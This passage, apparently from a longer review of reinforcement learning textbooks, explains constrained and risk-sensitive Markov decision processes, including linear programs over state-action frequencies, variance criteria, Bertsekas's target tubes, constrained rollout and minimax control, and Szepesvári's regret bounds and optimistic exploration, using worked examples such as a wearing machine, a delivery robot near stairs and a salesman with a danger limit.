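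An example shows why the last step, the division, matters. Suppose a machine is either good or worn. A good machine can run fast, which earns 10 and has a 0.5 probability of wearing it out, or slowly, which earns 4 and has a 0.1 probability of doing so. A worn machine spends one period under repair, earns nothing and is then good again. Repairs may take at most 20% of the time.

Let $f$, $g$ and $w$ be the shares of time spent running fast, running slowly and under repair. Flow balance for the worn state requires $w = 0.5f + 0.1g$, and normalisation requires $f + g + w = 1$. Running fast earns a higher reward, so the best policy uses the whole repair allowance and $w = 0.2$. The two equations then give $f = 0.3$ and $g = 0.5$, with an average reward of 5. The machine is in the good state 80% of the time, so the policy there is to run fast with probability $0.3 / 0.8 = 0.375$.

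A machine that runs fast with probability 0.45 whenever it is good will spend about 21.9% of its time under repair, which breaks the limit. It is easy to mistake 0.45 for the correct probability because the solution lies 45% of the way from the frequencies of "always slow" to those of "always fast".

### Why the best policy may be random

Without constraints, randomising never helps. Gong's notes prove this from the fact that an average cannot exceed the largest number in it, so the agent can do no better than always taking the best action. The argument fails when always taking the best action would exceed the cost limit. For example, the machine with two speeds has only two deterministic policies, one that exceeds the limit and one that incurs no cost.

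*On the Empirical State-Action Frequencies in Markov Decision Processes Under General Policies* (Mannor and Tsitsiklis, 2005) cites Theorem 8.9.3 of Puterman's book for the geometry behind this. The state-action frequencies that policies can achieve are the weighted averages of those of the deterministic policies, and they form a polytope, a many-sided solid with flat faces. In the unichain models defined below, each corner represents the frequencies of a deterministic policy. A linear objective always has a maximum at some corner, so unconstrained problems have deterministic solutions. A cost limit cuts through the polytope and creates new corners, which represent mixtures of two or more deterministic policies.

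Counting equations shows how much randomisation is necessary. Suppose the process keeps returning to all of $n$ states. One of the $n$ balance equations follows from the others, so together with normalisation there are $n$ independent equations. At a corner, the number of positive frequencies cannot exceed the number of independent equations. Each state needs at least one positive frequency, so without constraints each state has exactly one, which means a single action. Each cost constraint adds one equation and so allows one extra action in some state. *Randomized and Past-Dependent Policies for Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* proves the general result for unichain models: with $K$ constraints, it is never necessary to randomise in more than $K$ states, however many states the model has.

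An engineer may still not want a controller that acts at random. For a single constraint, the same paper shows that a round-robin type of policy, which needs no randomness, is also optimal. The two-speed machine, for example, could run fast in every fourth period. This policy has the same long-run averages as the random one but is much steadier. Over 100 periods, its cost is exactly 25, while the random policy has about a 45% chance of exceeding 25. Both policies satisfy the constraint because it limits only the long-run average.

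### Damage that cannot be undone

Mannor and Tsitsiklis note that Puterman and Derman both assume a unichain model when they characterise these frequencies. In a unichain model, each deterministic policy eventually leads the process into a single group of states, wherever it starts, and keeps it moving among them. The wearing machine is unichain because repair always returns it to good condition.

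The unichain assumption rules out many of the cases where safety matters most. Suppose that careless use can destroy a machine permanently and careful use never does. Under a careful policy, a working machine works forever and a destroyed one stays destroyed. Where the process settles therefore depends on where it started, which makes the model multichain. Puterman devotes Chapter 9 largely to multichain models and includes linear programs for them, but constraints don't appear in any of that chapter's headings. It can also be hard to tell whether a model is unichain. Kallenberg cites a proof by Tsitsiklis that checking this is NP-complete in general, so no known method is fast for every large model.

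In a multichain model, the optimal policy may have to change with time. Kallenberg gives an example with three states, A, B and C. The process never leaves B once it gets there. B gives a reward of 1 per period, and A and C give none. The process moves from A to B or C, and from C it can stay or move to B. It starts in A with probability 1/4, in B with probability 3/16 and in C with probability 9/16. The expected share of time in B must be between 1/4 and 1/2.

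Always moving from A to B gives B a share of $1/4 + 3/16 = 7/16$. The allowance permits another 1/16, which has to come from C. The optimal policy moves from C to B with probability 1/9 in the first period, and never again. No policy that uses the same probabilities in every period can do this. If such a policy leaves C with any positive probability, the process always ends up in B eventually, and B's share is 1. The best policy with fixed probabilities therefore never leaves C, which gives B a share of 7/16.

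As with the delivery robot's falls, the limit holds only on average across runs. Any single run spends either all of its long-run time in B or none of it. If B were a state of permanent breakdown and the limit were 1%, a policy that destroyed one machine in a hundred would satisfy the limit.

*On constrained Markov decision processes* (1996) describes a related problem. When the limits apply to expected frequencies, the only optimal policy of a multichain model may violate Bellman's principle of optimality, which requires the rest of an optimal plan to remain optimal from whatever state the process has reached. In Kallenberg's example, a process still in state C after the first period must not move to a state one step away that would give a reward in every period from then on. Limits that must hold on every run, rather than in expectation, avoid this problem.

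Arie Hordijk and Kallenberg solved the general case, where the optimal policy is randomised and depends on time, in *Constrained Undiscounted Stochastic Dynamic Programming*. Their solution is mainly of theoretical interest because the algorithm starts from a list of every deterministic policy, and Kallenberg calls the number of calculations prohibitive. With 20 states and three actions in each, the list has about 3.5 billion policies. *Achieving Target State-Action Frequencies in Multichain Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes* later introduced a simpler form of policy that follows one fixed rule at first and switches to another at a random time.

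### Constraints with discounted rewards

Most reinforcement learning uses discounted rewards, which Puterman treats in Chapter 6. Section 6.9, on pages 223 to 230, covers linear programming for that case. Its headings are about setting up the program, the link between its solutions and policies, and an example. None mentions constraints, although adding them is easy. The course notes *Linear programming formulation*, which refer to Section 6.9 for the details, define a discounted frequency in which later visits count less:

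$$x(s,a) = (1-\gamma) \sum_{t=1}^{\infty} \gamma^{t-1} \Pr(S_t = s, A_t = a)$$

The factor $1 - \gamma$ makes the frequencies add up to 1. Flow balance gains a term for the starting state, where $\beta(j)$ is the probability of starting in $j$:

$$\sum_a x(j,a) = (1-\gamma)\,\beta(j) + \gamma \sum_{s,a} p(j \mid s,a)\, x(s,a)$$

A limit $d$ on the total discounted cost then becomes $\sum_{s,a} c(s,a)\,x(s,a) \le (1-\gamma)\,d$. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) also includes a linear program for constrained discounted problems, so the technique is still current.

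The discounted version suits safety better in several ways than the long-run average version in Section 8.9. Kallenberg notes that constrained discounted problems always have an optimal policy that stays the same over time, and that they are much easier to analyse. Permanent damage therefore needs no special treatment. Discounting also counts harm that a long-run average ignores. A fire in the first week, however destructive, adds nothing to the average cost over an infinite future if the machine is later rebuilt and has no more fires. The average also ignores a dangerous start-up phase, because the process passes through those states only once. Their frequencies are therefore zero, and the algorithm allows any action in them. With discounting at $\gamma = 0.99$, a cost in the first period counts in full, and one a hundred periods later still counts for 37%.

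In an ordinary discounted problem, a single policy is best from every starting state. Kallenberg points out that there is generally no such policy when the problem has constraints, so the starting probabilities have to be part of the problem. If the process starts where some cost is unavoidable, less of the cost limit remains for the rest of the run, and the best action in a later state may be different. A policy computed for one starting state may therefore break the limit when used from another.

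### What the variance criterion measures

Puterman introduces criteria for comparing policies in Section 4.1 (pages 74 to 79), under the headings "Some Preliminaries", "The Expected Total Reward Criteria" and "Optimal Policies". None of these headings refers to expected utility or attitudes to risk, although researchers had proposed criteria that account for risk long before the book. *A Utility Criterion for Markov Decision Processes* develops an exponential utility, and *Mean, Variance, and Probabilistic Criteria in Finite Markov Decision Processes* (White, 1988) surveys the alternatives. In Puterman's table of contents, only the heading of Section 8.9.3, "Variance Criteria", refers to a risk-sensitive criterion.

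It follows the sections on frequencies and constraints for a good reason, since the variance of the reward in a typical period also depends only on the frequencies:

$$V(x) = \sum_{s,a} r(s,a)^2\, x(s,a) - \Big(\sum_{s,a} r(s,a)\, x(s,a)\Big)^2$$

*Variance-Penalized Markov Decision Processes* uses frequencies in this way to penalise variability in the stream of rewards. The problem is no longer a linear program, because $V$ contains a square, but its shape makes the form of the answer easy to see. Subtracting $k$ times the variance from the mean gives

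$$\sum_{s,a} \big(r(s,a) - k\,r(s,a)^2\big)\, x(s,a) + k \Big(\sum_{s,a} r(s,a)\, x(s,a)\Big)^2$$

This is a linear expression plus a positive multiple of a square, so it is convex in $x$. A convex function on a polytope has a maximum at a corner, and in a unichain model the corners correspond to deterministic policies. A decision maker who penalises variance therefore never needs to randomise.

The wearing machine shows this in numbers. The middle row is the random policy that was best under the repair limit.

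| Policy when the machine is good | Mean | Variance | Mean − 0.1 × variance | Mean − 0.2 × variance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always fast | 6.67 | 22.2 | 4.44 | 2.22 |
| Fast with probability 0.375 | 5.00 | 13.0 | 3.70 | 2.40 |
| Always slow | 3.64 | 1.3 | 3.50 | 3.37 |

As the penalty grows, the best policy changes from running fast to running slowly at a $k$ of about 0.145. The random policy is never best. At that $k$, it scores 3.1 while the other two score 3.4, because mixing two policies with different means adds variance.

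Penalising variance therefore cannot replace a repair limit. At $k = 0.1$, the machine is under repair a third of the time under the preferred policy, and at $k = 0.2$, the preferred policy earns less reward than the limit would have allowed. No value of $k$ makes the policy in the middle row optimal.

The variance of a single period, like the one-step deviation in Watson's bets, is little help in predicting how a whole run will go. Three reward streams can each pay 0 half of the time and 2 the other half, giving each a mean of 1 and a variance of 1 per period. The first alternates between the two amounts, the second is decided by a fair coin each period, and the third has only a 1% chance of switching each period. Over 100 periods, the standard deviation of the total is 0 for the first stream, 10 for the second and about 75 for the third. The criterion doesn't capture this difference, which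 matters to someone who fears a long run of bad periods.

Controlling the variance of the total reward is much harder. *Mean-Variance Optimization in Markov Decision Processes* (2011) also uses frequencies, but the state has to include the reward collected so far, and the linear program generally grows exponentially with the length of the run. For discounted rewards, *Mean-Variance Optimization of Discrete Time Discounted Markov Decision Processes* (2017) minimises the variance while holding the mean fixed. Variance involves a square, so this problem cannot be written as a linear program, and the paper leaves open whether a deterministic policy is always optimal.

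### What the designer must know beforehand

The designer must know the transition probabilities before starting the calculation, because they appear in every balance equation. Errors in them can cause the policy to violate the constraint. If running the wearing machine fast makes it worn with probability 0.6, but the designer believes the figure is 0.5, the policy calculated as optimal will keep the machine under repair 22.3% of the time instead of 20%. The solver will still report that the limit holds, because it uses the designer's figure.

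*Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) explains why state-action frequencies are little use for adding a safety margin by solving the program for a range of possible transition probabilities. When those probabilities are uncertain, the set of possible frequencies is uncertain too, so the decision maker no longer has a fixed polytope to search. The frequencies remain useful when only the rewards are uncertain.

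Size also limits the method, because the linear program has a variable for every pair of state and action. This is manageable for a warehouse, but a robot with ten sensors, each with ten possible readings, has ten billion states. *The Linear Programming Approach*, by Hernández-Lerma and Lasserre, extends the theory to continuous states and actions and approximates the infinite problem with finite programs, but this is well beyond a first course. Some courses may not teach even the basic method for constraints. Gong's notes from a 2024 graduate course at Georgia Tech cover much of Puterman's book, including the linear programs for discounted and average rewards, but their table of contents lists nothing on constraints or variance.

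The method involves no learning. The designer computes the policy before the machine takes its first action, so the machine does not explore and cannot do harm by exploring. Readers who don't know the transition probabilities would have to go to research papers such as *Adaptive control of constrained Markov chains* (1991), which shows that a controller that starts the constrained problem with no knowledge of them can eventually do as well as if it had known them from the start. But the paper's criteria concern only the long run, so a controller could meet them however much damage it did in its first thousand periods.

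## Which kinds of constraint and risk does Bertsekas teach?

Bertsekas teaches limits that hold on every run, whereas Puterman's linear program limits a long-run average. Bertsekas's main method for such per-run limits needs a model or simulator that predicts exactly what each action will do. According to the contents list of *A Course in Reinforcement Learning* (second edition, 2025), Section 2.5 covers constraints and Section 2.12 covers worst cases. None of the listed headings mentions a risk measure or a limit on expected cost.

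Bertsekas uses the vocabulary of control engineering, in which an action is a control $u$ and the aim is to minimise total cost instead of maximising reward. In a deterministic problem, applying control $u_k$ in state $x_k$ costs $g_k(x_k, u_k)$ and leads to state $x_{k+1} = f_k(x_k, u_k)$.

### Limits on actions and states

Bertsekas (2024), in *Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning*, a paper that draws heavily on his recent books, requires every policy to choose its control from a set $U(x)$ that depends on the current state. The Bellman equation then minimises over that set:

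$$J^*(x) = \min_{u \in U(x)} \big\{ g(x,u) + \alpha J^*(f(x,u)) \big\}$$

Here $J^*(x)$ is the lowest achievable total cost from state $x$, and $\alpha$ is the discount factor. Limits on single actions need no special algorithm, as with the memory controller's legal commands.

Limits on the state are harder, because the controller influences the state only through its actions. Suppose a robot is 8 cells from the top of a staircase and moving towards it at 3 cells per step. On each step it can change its speed by at most 1 before it moves. If it speeds up to 4, it will be 4 cells from the edge. Even if it then brakes as hard as possible, it will move 3 cells and then 2, which takes it over the edge. Speeding up made the fall unavoidable, although the robot broke no rule until two steps later.

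This matters in model predictive control (MPC), a method engineers use widely in chemical plants and elsewhere. At each step, the controller finds the sequence of controls that minimizes its objective over the next few steps, applies only the first control, and then solves the problem again from the new state. A controller that plans two steps ahead would allow the robot to speed up, because the robot would still be 1 cell from the edge at the end of the plan.

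Bertsekas's remedy is to shrink the set of permitted states so that the controller can always stay inside it. If $X$ is the original set, the designer starts with $X_N = X$ and works backwards:

$$X_k = \{\, x \in X : f(x,u) \in X_{k+1} \text{ for some } u \in U(x) \,\}$$

Each pass removes the states from which every control leads out of the next set. After enough passes, the only states left for the robot are those at least $v(v-1)/2$ cells from the edge, where $v$ is its speed. At speed 4 it needs 6 cells, so the reduced set excludes the state with that speed and only 4 cells left, and the controller won't speed up.

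Control engineers call this sequence of sets a target tube. Bertsekas first analysed how to keep a system inside one in his 1971 doctoral thesis. A harmless action may lead to a state with no safe way out, and target tubes deal with this difficulty, which Sutton and Barto leave out. But the designer must compute the tube before the controller starts work, which can take substantial computation. Bertsekas mentions that a simpler alternative is to replace the limit on the state with a penalty or barrier function added to the cost of each step.

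Stability, a central concern in MPC, doesn't guarantee that a system stays within limits. Bertsekas calls a policy stable if its total cost is finite from every starting state. He uses this definition for undiscounted problems with nonnegative costs, where the system can come to rest in a cost-free target state. In these problems, a finite total means that the costs eventually shrink toward zero. A heating controller could overshoot to 300 degrees before settling at 20 and still count as stable, as long as the overshoot has a finite cost.

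Bertsekas acknowledges that this definition of stability may mean very little with discounting. If each step costs at most 1 and the discount factor $\alpha$ is 0.99, the total discounted cost of any policy is at most 100, so even a policy that crashes on every step counts as "stable".

### Constrained rollout

A cap on the total damage in a run is a limit on the whole trajectory, the sequence of states and controls from start to finish. Bertsekas (2005), in *Rollout Algorithms for Constrained Dynamic Programming*, requires the trajectory to belong to a permitted set $C$. This can be any set for which a program can check membership, so it could express a fuel limit or a rule about the order of visits. A common case is a set of caps on $M$ totals:

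$$g^m_N(x_N) + \sum_{k=0}^{N-1} g^m_k(x_k, u_k) \le b_m, \qquad m = 1, \dots, M$$

An extension of dynamic programming can solve such problems exactly, but Bertsekas warns that the computation can be overwhelming. Constrained rollout looks for a good solution instead of the best one. It needs a base heuristic, which is any quick method that can complete a run from whatever state the system has reached. At each stage, the algorithm does the following:

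1. Try every allowed control and let the base heuristic complete the run from the resulting state.
2. Join each completion to the steps already taken, and discard the runs that break the constraint.
3. Find the cheapest remaining run and apply the control that it uses at the current stage.

The algorithm then repeats these steps from the new state. In symbols, it chooses the control that minimises

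$$g_k(x_k, u_k) + \tilde J(f_k(x_k, u_k))$$

among the controls whose completed runs belong to $C$, where $\tilde J$ is the cost of the heuristic's completion.

In his lecture slides, *Topics in Reinforcement Learning*, Bertsekas (2021) illustrates a trajectory constraint with a travelling salesman who starts in city A, visits B, C and D once each, and returns to A. In the version here, which uses made-up numbers, each road has a length and a danger score, and the total danger of the tour may not exceed 10.

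| Road | A–B | A–C | A–D | B–C | B–D | C–D |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Length (km) | 8 | 9 | 17 | 6 | 10 | 13 |
| Danger | 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |

The base heuristic always goes to the nearest city not yet visited. From A it produces the tour A–B–C–D–A, which is 44 km long and has a danger of 8. Rollout tries every possible next city, both at A and at the city it chooses there:

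| Choice | Completed tour | Length (km) | Danger | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| From A to B | A–B–C–D–A | 44 | 8 | Permitted |
| From A to C | A–C–B–D–A | 42 | 9 | Chosen |
| From A to D | A–D–B–C–A | 42 | 9 | Permitted (tie) |
| From C to B | A–C–B–D–A | 42 | 9 | Chosen |
| From C to D | A–C–D–B–A | 40 | 13 | Discarded |

Only D is left after B, so the final tour is A–C–B–D–A, which is 2 km shorter than the heuristic's tour. Without the danger limit, rollout would have chosen the 40 km tour. The road from C to D is the most dangerous on the map, but the limit does not ban it, and the heuristic's tour uses it. Whether the salesman can take that road without exceeding the limit depends on the rest of the tour, so a fixed list of forbidden actions cannot replace the limit.

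The 42 km tour happens to be the best permitted one, but rollout doesn't guarantee this. Bertsekas proves that the final run satisfies the constraint and costs no more than the heuristic's run, under two conditions. The heuristic's run from the starting state must be permitted, and the heuristic must be sequentially improving. This second condition requires two things of the heuristic whenever it takes one step along its own run and starts again from there:

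- The cost of that step plus the cost of the new completion must not exceed the cost of the original completion.
- If the earlier steps followed by the original completion made a permitted run, the run with the new completion must also be permitted.

A heuristic meets both requirements if restarting it partway along its own run always reproduces the rest of that run. The nearest-city rule does this if it always breaks ties the same way. With such a heuristic, the best run found so far is always among the runs that rollout considers at the next stage. Rollout therefore always has a permitted run to choose, and the run it chooses never has a higher cost than the one before.

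Other heuristics can leave rollout with no permitted choice. Suppose the danger limit is 8, and the heuristic finds the tour A–B–C–D–A from A but goes to D when restarted at B. The trial through B then has a danger of 13, and the trials through C and D have a danger of 9. Rollout discards all three, although it started with a permitted tour. Bertsekas's fortified version avoids this by storing the best permitted run found so far and following it until a trial finds another permitted run that is no more expensive. Its result is always permitted and never worse than the heuristic's run, even if the heuristic is not sequentially improving.

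However, both versions need a permitted run to start from, and Bertsekas concedes that finding a suitable heuristic may not be easy. With a single cap, ordinary dynamic programming can find the run with the smallest capped total. If that run exceeds the cap, every run does. In the example, the lowest possible danger is 8, so no run can meet a limit of 7.

He also suggests including in the state how much of each resource has already been used. The heuristic can then take this into account, for example by choosing safer roads once the salesman has used most of the danger allowance. Another variant keeps several partial runs instead of one, which takes more computation but may give a better result.

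The basic method takes little computation. With 20 cities, it runs the heuristic 190 times, while there are about $1.2 \times 10^{17}$ possible tours. It also offers an unusually firm guarantee. Bertsekas says his 2019 book covers a broad range of methods that are worth trying on hard problems, but warns that their performance may be "less than solid" across a wide range of problems.

The guarantee depends on the problem being deterministic, because the algorithm can discard a run that breaks the constraint only if the run's outcome is predictable. Bertsekas writes that the algorithm has no straightforward extension to stochastic or minimax problems. In the delivery robot example, a single simulated trip past the staircase would almost certainly end safely, so rollout would accept the route despite the small chance of a fall.

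Ordinary rollout with a fixed base policy is one round of policy iteration, so a designer can repeat it to keep improving the policy. In 2005, Bertsekas could not connect constrained rollout to policy iteration in this way, and he knew of no counterpart to policy iteration for constrained problems, even when the constraints were simple caps on totals. A student therefore cannot get a constrained learning algorithm just by adding a constraint to the policy iteration methods in the rest of the course.

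### Planning for the worst case

Minimax control allows for uncertainty without using probabilities. The designer lists the disturbances $w$ that could occur after each control, and the controller minimises the cost of the worst of them:

$$J(x) = \min_{u \in U(x)} \; \max_{w \in W(x,u)} \big[\, g(x,u,w) + J(f(x,u,w)) \,\big]$$

Minimax rollout replaces $J$ on the right side of this equation with the worst-case cost of following a base policy from the next state onward, which avoids solving the equation exactly. The controller computes the resulting worst-case cost for every control and chooses the control with the lowest. A single simulated run isn't enough to find the worst-case cost, because disturbances may still take their worst values after the base policy takes over.

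Games are a natural application of minimax methods, because the opponent is trying to cause the worst outcome for the player. For the second edition of the course book, Bertsekas added material to Section 2.12 on MPC for minimax problems and computer chess. He also covers minimax problems and chess in Lecture 11 of his 2025 course.

A minimax controller and a limit on expected cost can lead to opposite choices. With an average damage limit of 1 point per trip, the delivery robot took the stair route. The worst return is −890 on the stair route and 7 in the corridor, so a minimax controller takes the corridor.

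The minimax controller ignores probability, so its choice depends on which disasters the designer lists, and it can also choose the stairs. Suppose there is a one-in-a-billion chance that the corridor ceiling collapses and does 1,000 points of damage. The worst return in the corridor, counting a scrape as well, is then −993, so the minimax controller takes the stairs, and the robot falls about once in a thousand trips.

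A minimax controller makes the worst outcome as good as possible, but that outcome may still be unacceptable. The designer can impose a limit by assigning an infinite cost to every forbidden state. If the number of steps is fixed and all other costs are finite, the minimax cost from a state is then finite exactly when the controller can avoid the forbidden states whatever the disturbances do. This extends the target tube to uncertain systems, since a state stays in the tube only if some control works against every disturbance.

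The distance the braking robot needs to stop depends heavily on the list of disturbances. If its brakes always work, it needs 6 cells to stop from speed 4. If they can fail on one step, it needs 10, because in the worst case it moves 4 cells before it starts to slow down. If they can fail on every step, no distance is enough to guarantee that it stops.

A cap on total damage under uncertainty is harder to combine with these methods, because constrained rollout does not extend easily to minimax problems. In principle, the designer could add the damage so far to the state and forbid totals above the cap. But the exact calculation would then have to cover every combination of state and damage, and rollout is meant to avoid that growth in computation.

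### Exponential cost and other risk measures

The course book's table of contents lists no section on exponential cost, variance or CVaR, and none of the 2024 and 2025 lecture titles refer to them. The book or lectures may still cover these criteria in an exercise or a remark that the headings don't show.

Mathematical difficulty would be a poor reason to leave out exponential cost. For a run of fixed length without discounting, minimising $\frac{1}{\theta} \log \mathbb{E}[e^{\theta \times \text{total cost}}]$ with $\theta > 0$ leads to a one-step equation much like the usual one:

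$$V_k(x) = \min_{u \in U(x)} \mathbb{E}\big[\, e^{\theta g(x,u,w)}\, V_{k+1}(f(x,u,w)) \,\big]$$

The exponential of a sum is a product of exponentials, so each stage multiplies the future value instead of adding to it. Dynamic programming still works backwards from the end, one stage at a time.

This criterion would also connect two subjects the course does teach, because it approaches the expected cost as $\theta$ nears 0 and the worst case as $\theta$ becomes very large. In terms of returns, the stair route scores −211 when $\theta$ is 0.01, −821 when it is 0.1 and −883 when it is 1, approaching the worst return of −890. A student who knows only the two extremes can ignore the spread of outcomes or plan for the worst one, but has no method for anything in between.

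Some of the simplifications that Bertsekas teaches can also hide rare dangers. To estimate future costs, Bertsekas suggests solving a simpler version of the problem, which may leave out some constraints or ignore some kinds of uncertainty. One common simplification, certainty equivalence, replaces random quantities with fixed typical values. On the stair route, the most likely outcome is that the robot doesn't fall, so if that outcome were used as the fixed value, the route would appear to earn 10 points on every trip. Certainty equivalence can be sensible when the uncertainty is small and symmetrical, but it leaves out the rare, harmful events that a risk-sensitive criterion is meant to account for.

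### Learning from data and harm during learning

Bertsekas's course covers hard limits on actions, states and whole runs, and his lectures have included constrained rollout since at least 2021. But in these methods the constraint is already known and the effects of actions can be predicted. The course book treats learning from data mostly separately, in Chapter 3, where none of the headings mention constraints. That chapter covers neural networks, the training of cost functions and policies, policy gradient methods (which adjust a policy's parameters step by step to improve its performance) and aggregation (which groups similar states).

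The 2019 book also introduces model-free approximation of Q-factors, Bertsekas's name for action values, on page 58. A learner could estimate an expected cost the same way it estimates an expected reward. To enforce a limit on that cost, it would also need a way to choose among policies using both estimates, such as an adjustable Lagrange multiplier. Neither the course book's headings nor the lecture titles list such a method.

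In his research, Bertsekas has worked on combining data and constraints more closely. *Data-driven Rollout for Deterministic Optimal Control* (Li, Johansson and colleagues, 2021), which he co-wrote, proposes a rollout algorithm that uses samples collected while a base policy controls the system, and extends it to trajectory constraints. If the base policy already satisfies the constraints, collecting the samples need not violate them. The method applies only to deterministic problems, so it does not learn to keep a random cost below a limit on average.

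Bertsekas doesn't give harm during learning its own heading either. He separates off-line training, which prepares cost estimates and possibly a base policy or target tube, from on-line play, which uses them to choose controls in real time. His leading example is AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, Go and other games, which learned by playing against itself. Losing a practice game does no damage, so its designers could let AlphaZero explore as freely as they liked.

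That reasoning does not cover a machine that has to keep learning while it works. Bertsekas comes closest in Section 2.11 of the course book, on adaptive control, where the controller does not fully know the system and replans as its information improves. Replanning helps only after new information arrives. If the braking robot's model assumes good brakes, but the real brakes reduce its speed by 1 only on every second step, the robot needs up to 16 cells instead of 6 to stop from speed 4. A target tube computed from the wrong model would let it get much too close to the stairs before it had any data showing the model was wrong.

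## What does Szepesvári teach about the cost of exploration?

Szepesvári measures the loss from exploration as regret, which is how much less reward a learner collects while learning than the best policy would have. He covers this mainly in Sections 3.1 and 3.2 of *Algorithms for Reinforcement Learning* (pages 37 to 46). Lost reward is the only harm from exploration that regret measures. The guarantees that limit regret also require that the learner can recover from every mistake.

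### Risk and constraints elsewhere in the book

The book's table of contents has no section on constraints or risk. On page 4, Szepesvári briefly notes that the designer can handle action constraints by listing the admissible actions for each state or by having the system replace a forbidden action with a permitted one.

Szepesvári's gambling example on page 5 can be adapted to measure safety. A gambler wants to maximise the probability of reaching a target fortune. The reward is 1 when she reaches it and 0 otherwise, so without discounting her expected total reward equals that probability. If the reward is instead 1 for entering a state of failure that ends the run, a policy's value is its probability of failure. On page 11, Szepesvári lists the probability of a future event among the things that value prediction can estimate, and cites work on power grid failures. A student who has read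 Chapter 2 can therefore estimate how likely a fixed policy is to cause an accident. But Chapter 3, which is about finding good policies, has no method for keeping that probability below a limit.

Szepesvári also gives practical advice about policies that get worse during learning. Methods that improve a policy before fully evaluating it can produce one much worse than the last. On page 54, he says it is common to store all the policies, test them after learning and keep the best. On page 57, he warns that switching to a very different policy may be dangerous when the value estimates are inaccurate, and suggests smaller changes. He is worried about the algorithm failing to recover, not about the damage bad policies could do.

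The further-reading chapter mentions "other optimization criteria" on page 63 and cites two papers with risk in their titles, one by Heger and one by Vivek Borkar and Sean Meyn. Szepesvári says on his web page for the book, titled *Algorithms of Reinforcement Learning*, that the book cites 207 works. It does not cite Altman's book on constrained MDPs.

### What regret measures

Section 3.1 sorts learning problems by what the learner is trying to achieve. In active learning, it has to find a good policy from a limited number of trials. Szepesvári points out on page 40 that the rewards it receives along the way don't matter, so the only reason not to try an action is strong evidence that another is better. Harm during learning counts for nothing under this goal. In online learning, rewards count from the first step, and regret after $T$ steps is

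$$\text{Regret}_T = T\rho^* - \sum_{t=1}^{T} R_t$$

where $\rho^*$ is the highest long-run average reward that any policy can achieve. (This follows Szepesvári's definition in words on page 42. His formula on page 43 has the opposite sign.) If regret grows more slowly than $T$, the learner's average reward approaches the best possible.

Suppose each trip by the delivery robot from the earlier examples counts as one step. The stair route averages 9.1 points and the corridor 7.5, so $\rho^*$ is 9.1. A robot that always takes the corridor has a regret of 1.6 points per trip, or 1,600 over a thousand trips. One that always takes the stairs has an expected regret of zero, even though it falls about once in a thousand trips, so the more careful robot counts as the worse learner under this measure.

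The designer could penalize falls more heavily, but regret would still be a sum, so one fall that does 900 points of damage would add as much regret as 900 one-point scrapes against the wall.

### Optimism in the face of uncertainty

Szepesvári introduces exploration with bandit problems, which are MDPs with a single state. A learner that always takes the action with the best average so far can get stuck with a worse one, because a few unlucky results may put it off the best action for good. The principle of optimism in the face of uncertainty avoids this by scoring each action at the top of its plausible range. The UCB1 algorithm takes the action with the highest score

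$$U_t(a) = \bar r_t(a) + R\sqrt{\frac{2\log t}{n_t(a)}}$$

where $\bar r_t(a)$ is the action's average reward so far, $n_t(a)$ is the number of times the learner has tried it, and all rewards lie between $-R$ and $R$. An action with few tries gets a large bonus. If it turns out to be worse than hoped, new results bring its score down, so mistaken optimism corrects itself.

On page 39, Szepesvári recommends a refinement that uses each action's estimated variance in place of the common range $R$. This often works better, but it favors more variable actions, which reverses the usual attitude to risk. Suppose two actions each average 5 points after 100 tries, with standard deviations of 1 and 10. If the standard deviation simply replaces $R$, their scores at step 200 are about 5.3 and 8.3, so the learner picks the more variable action. Subtracting a tenth of the variance from the mean would instead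 give scores of 4.9 and −5. The exploration bonus shrinks as the learner collects data, so the preference for variable actions is temporary, but it applies while the learner knows least about them.

UCRL2 extends optimism to problems with many states:

1. Record how often each action in each state has led to each next state, and the average reward.
2. Form the set of all MDPs that are plausible given these records.
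3. Find the MDP in this set, and the policy for it, that together give the highest average reward.
4. Follow that policy until the number of visits to some state-action pair has doubled, then plan again.

In other words, the learner acts as if the best plausible model were true. To find that model, the algorithm takes the estimated probabilities of the next states, adds some probability to the best state and removes the same amount from the worst ones. In Szepesvári's pseudocode on page 46, the amount is up to

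$$\frac{1}{2}\sqrt{\frac{14\,\log(2|A|t/\delta)}{n}}$$

where $|A|$ is the number of actions, $n$ is the number of times the learner has tried this action in this state, and $\delta$ is a small probability of error chosen by the user.

Suppose a robot has two actions, $\delta$ is 0.05, and the robot spent its first 1,000 steps on one route and broke down on 100 of them. The amount is then about 0.2. If a breakdown is the worst possible next state, the algorithm can remove the whole 10% chance of one from its model and plan as if the route never caused a breakdown. With the same breakdown rate, breakdowns would not appear in the model until the robot had used the route about 4,500 times and broken down about 450 times. Smaller constants would shorten the delay, but the adjustment would still favour the good outcomes.

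This optimism makes it possible to prove that regret grows slowly. One of the results Szepesvári reports on page 43 is

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{Regret}_T] = O\big(D\,|X|\sqrt{|A|\,T\log T}\,\big)$$

where $|X|$ is the number of states, $D$ is the diameter, explained below, and $O$ means "up to a constant factor". Another bound grows only with $\log T$, but divides by the gap $g$ between the average rewards of the best policy and the second best. Rare disasters can make this gap tiny, because the bounds assume rewards between 0 and 1. Scaling the delivery robot's range of −890 to 10 points to fit reduces the stair route's advantage from 1.6 points to about 0.0018, and dividing by that multiplies the bound by more than 500.

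### The assumption that the learner can always recover

The diameter is the average length of the longest trip between any two states, when the learner uses the quickest policy for each trip:

$$D = \max_{s \ne s'} \min_\pi \mathbb{E}[\text{steps from } s \text{ to } s' \text{ under } \pi]$$

A finite diameter means that the learner can get from any state to any other. Szepesvári introduces regret under a stronger assumption, that every deterministic policy eventually visits every state. He calls such models unichain, but Puterman's wider definition also allows states that the process leaves for good. The algorithm in *Active Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (2019) relies on ergodicity to recover from poor policies, but the paper notes that regret minimisation does not need ergodicity.

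Szepesvári's example of why exploration must be systematic satisfies only the weaker condition. The states form a row, and two of the three actions move left while the third moves right. A policy that always moves left never reaches the right-hand end, but the diameter is finite because the learner can get from any state to any other. With 20 states, a learner that picks actions at random takes more than 3 million steps on average to get from the left end to the right, while one that goes straight there takes 19. If the reward is at the right-hand end, bold exploration clearly helps, and the learner can always go back.

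Now suppose a robot works in a room where it gets 0.5 points per step. A door it has never opened leads to a second room. In one possible world, the second room gives 1 point per step and the door opens from both sides, so the diameter is 1. In the other, the second room gives no points and the door locks behind the robot, so the diameter is infinite. The robot can't tell which world it is in without going through the door.

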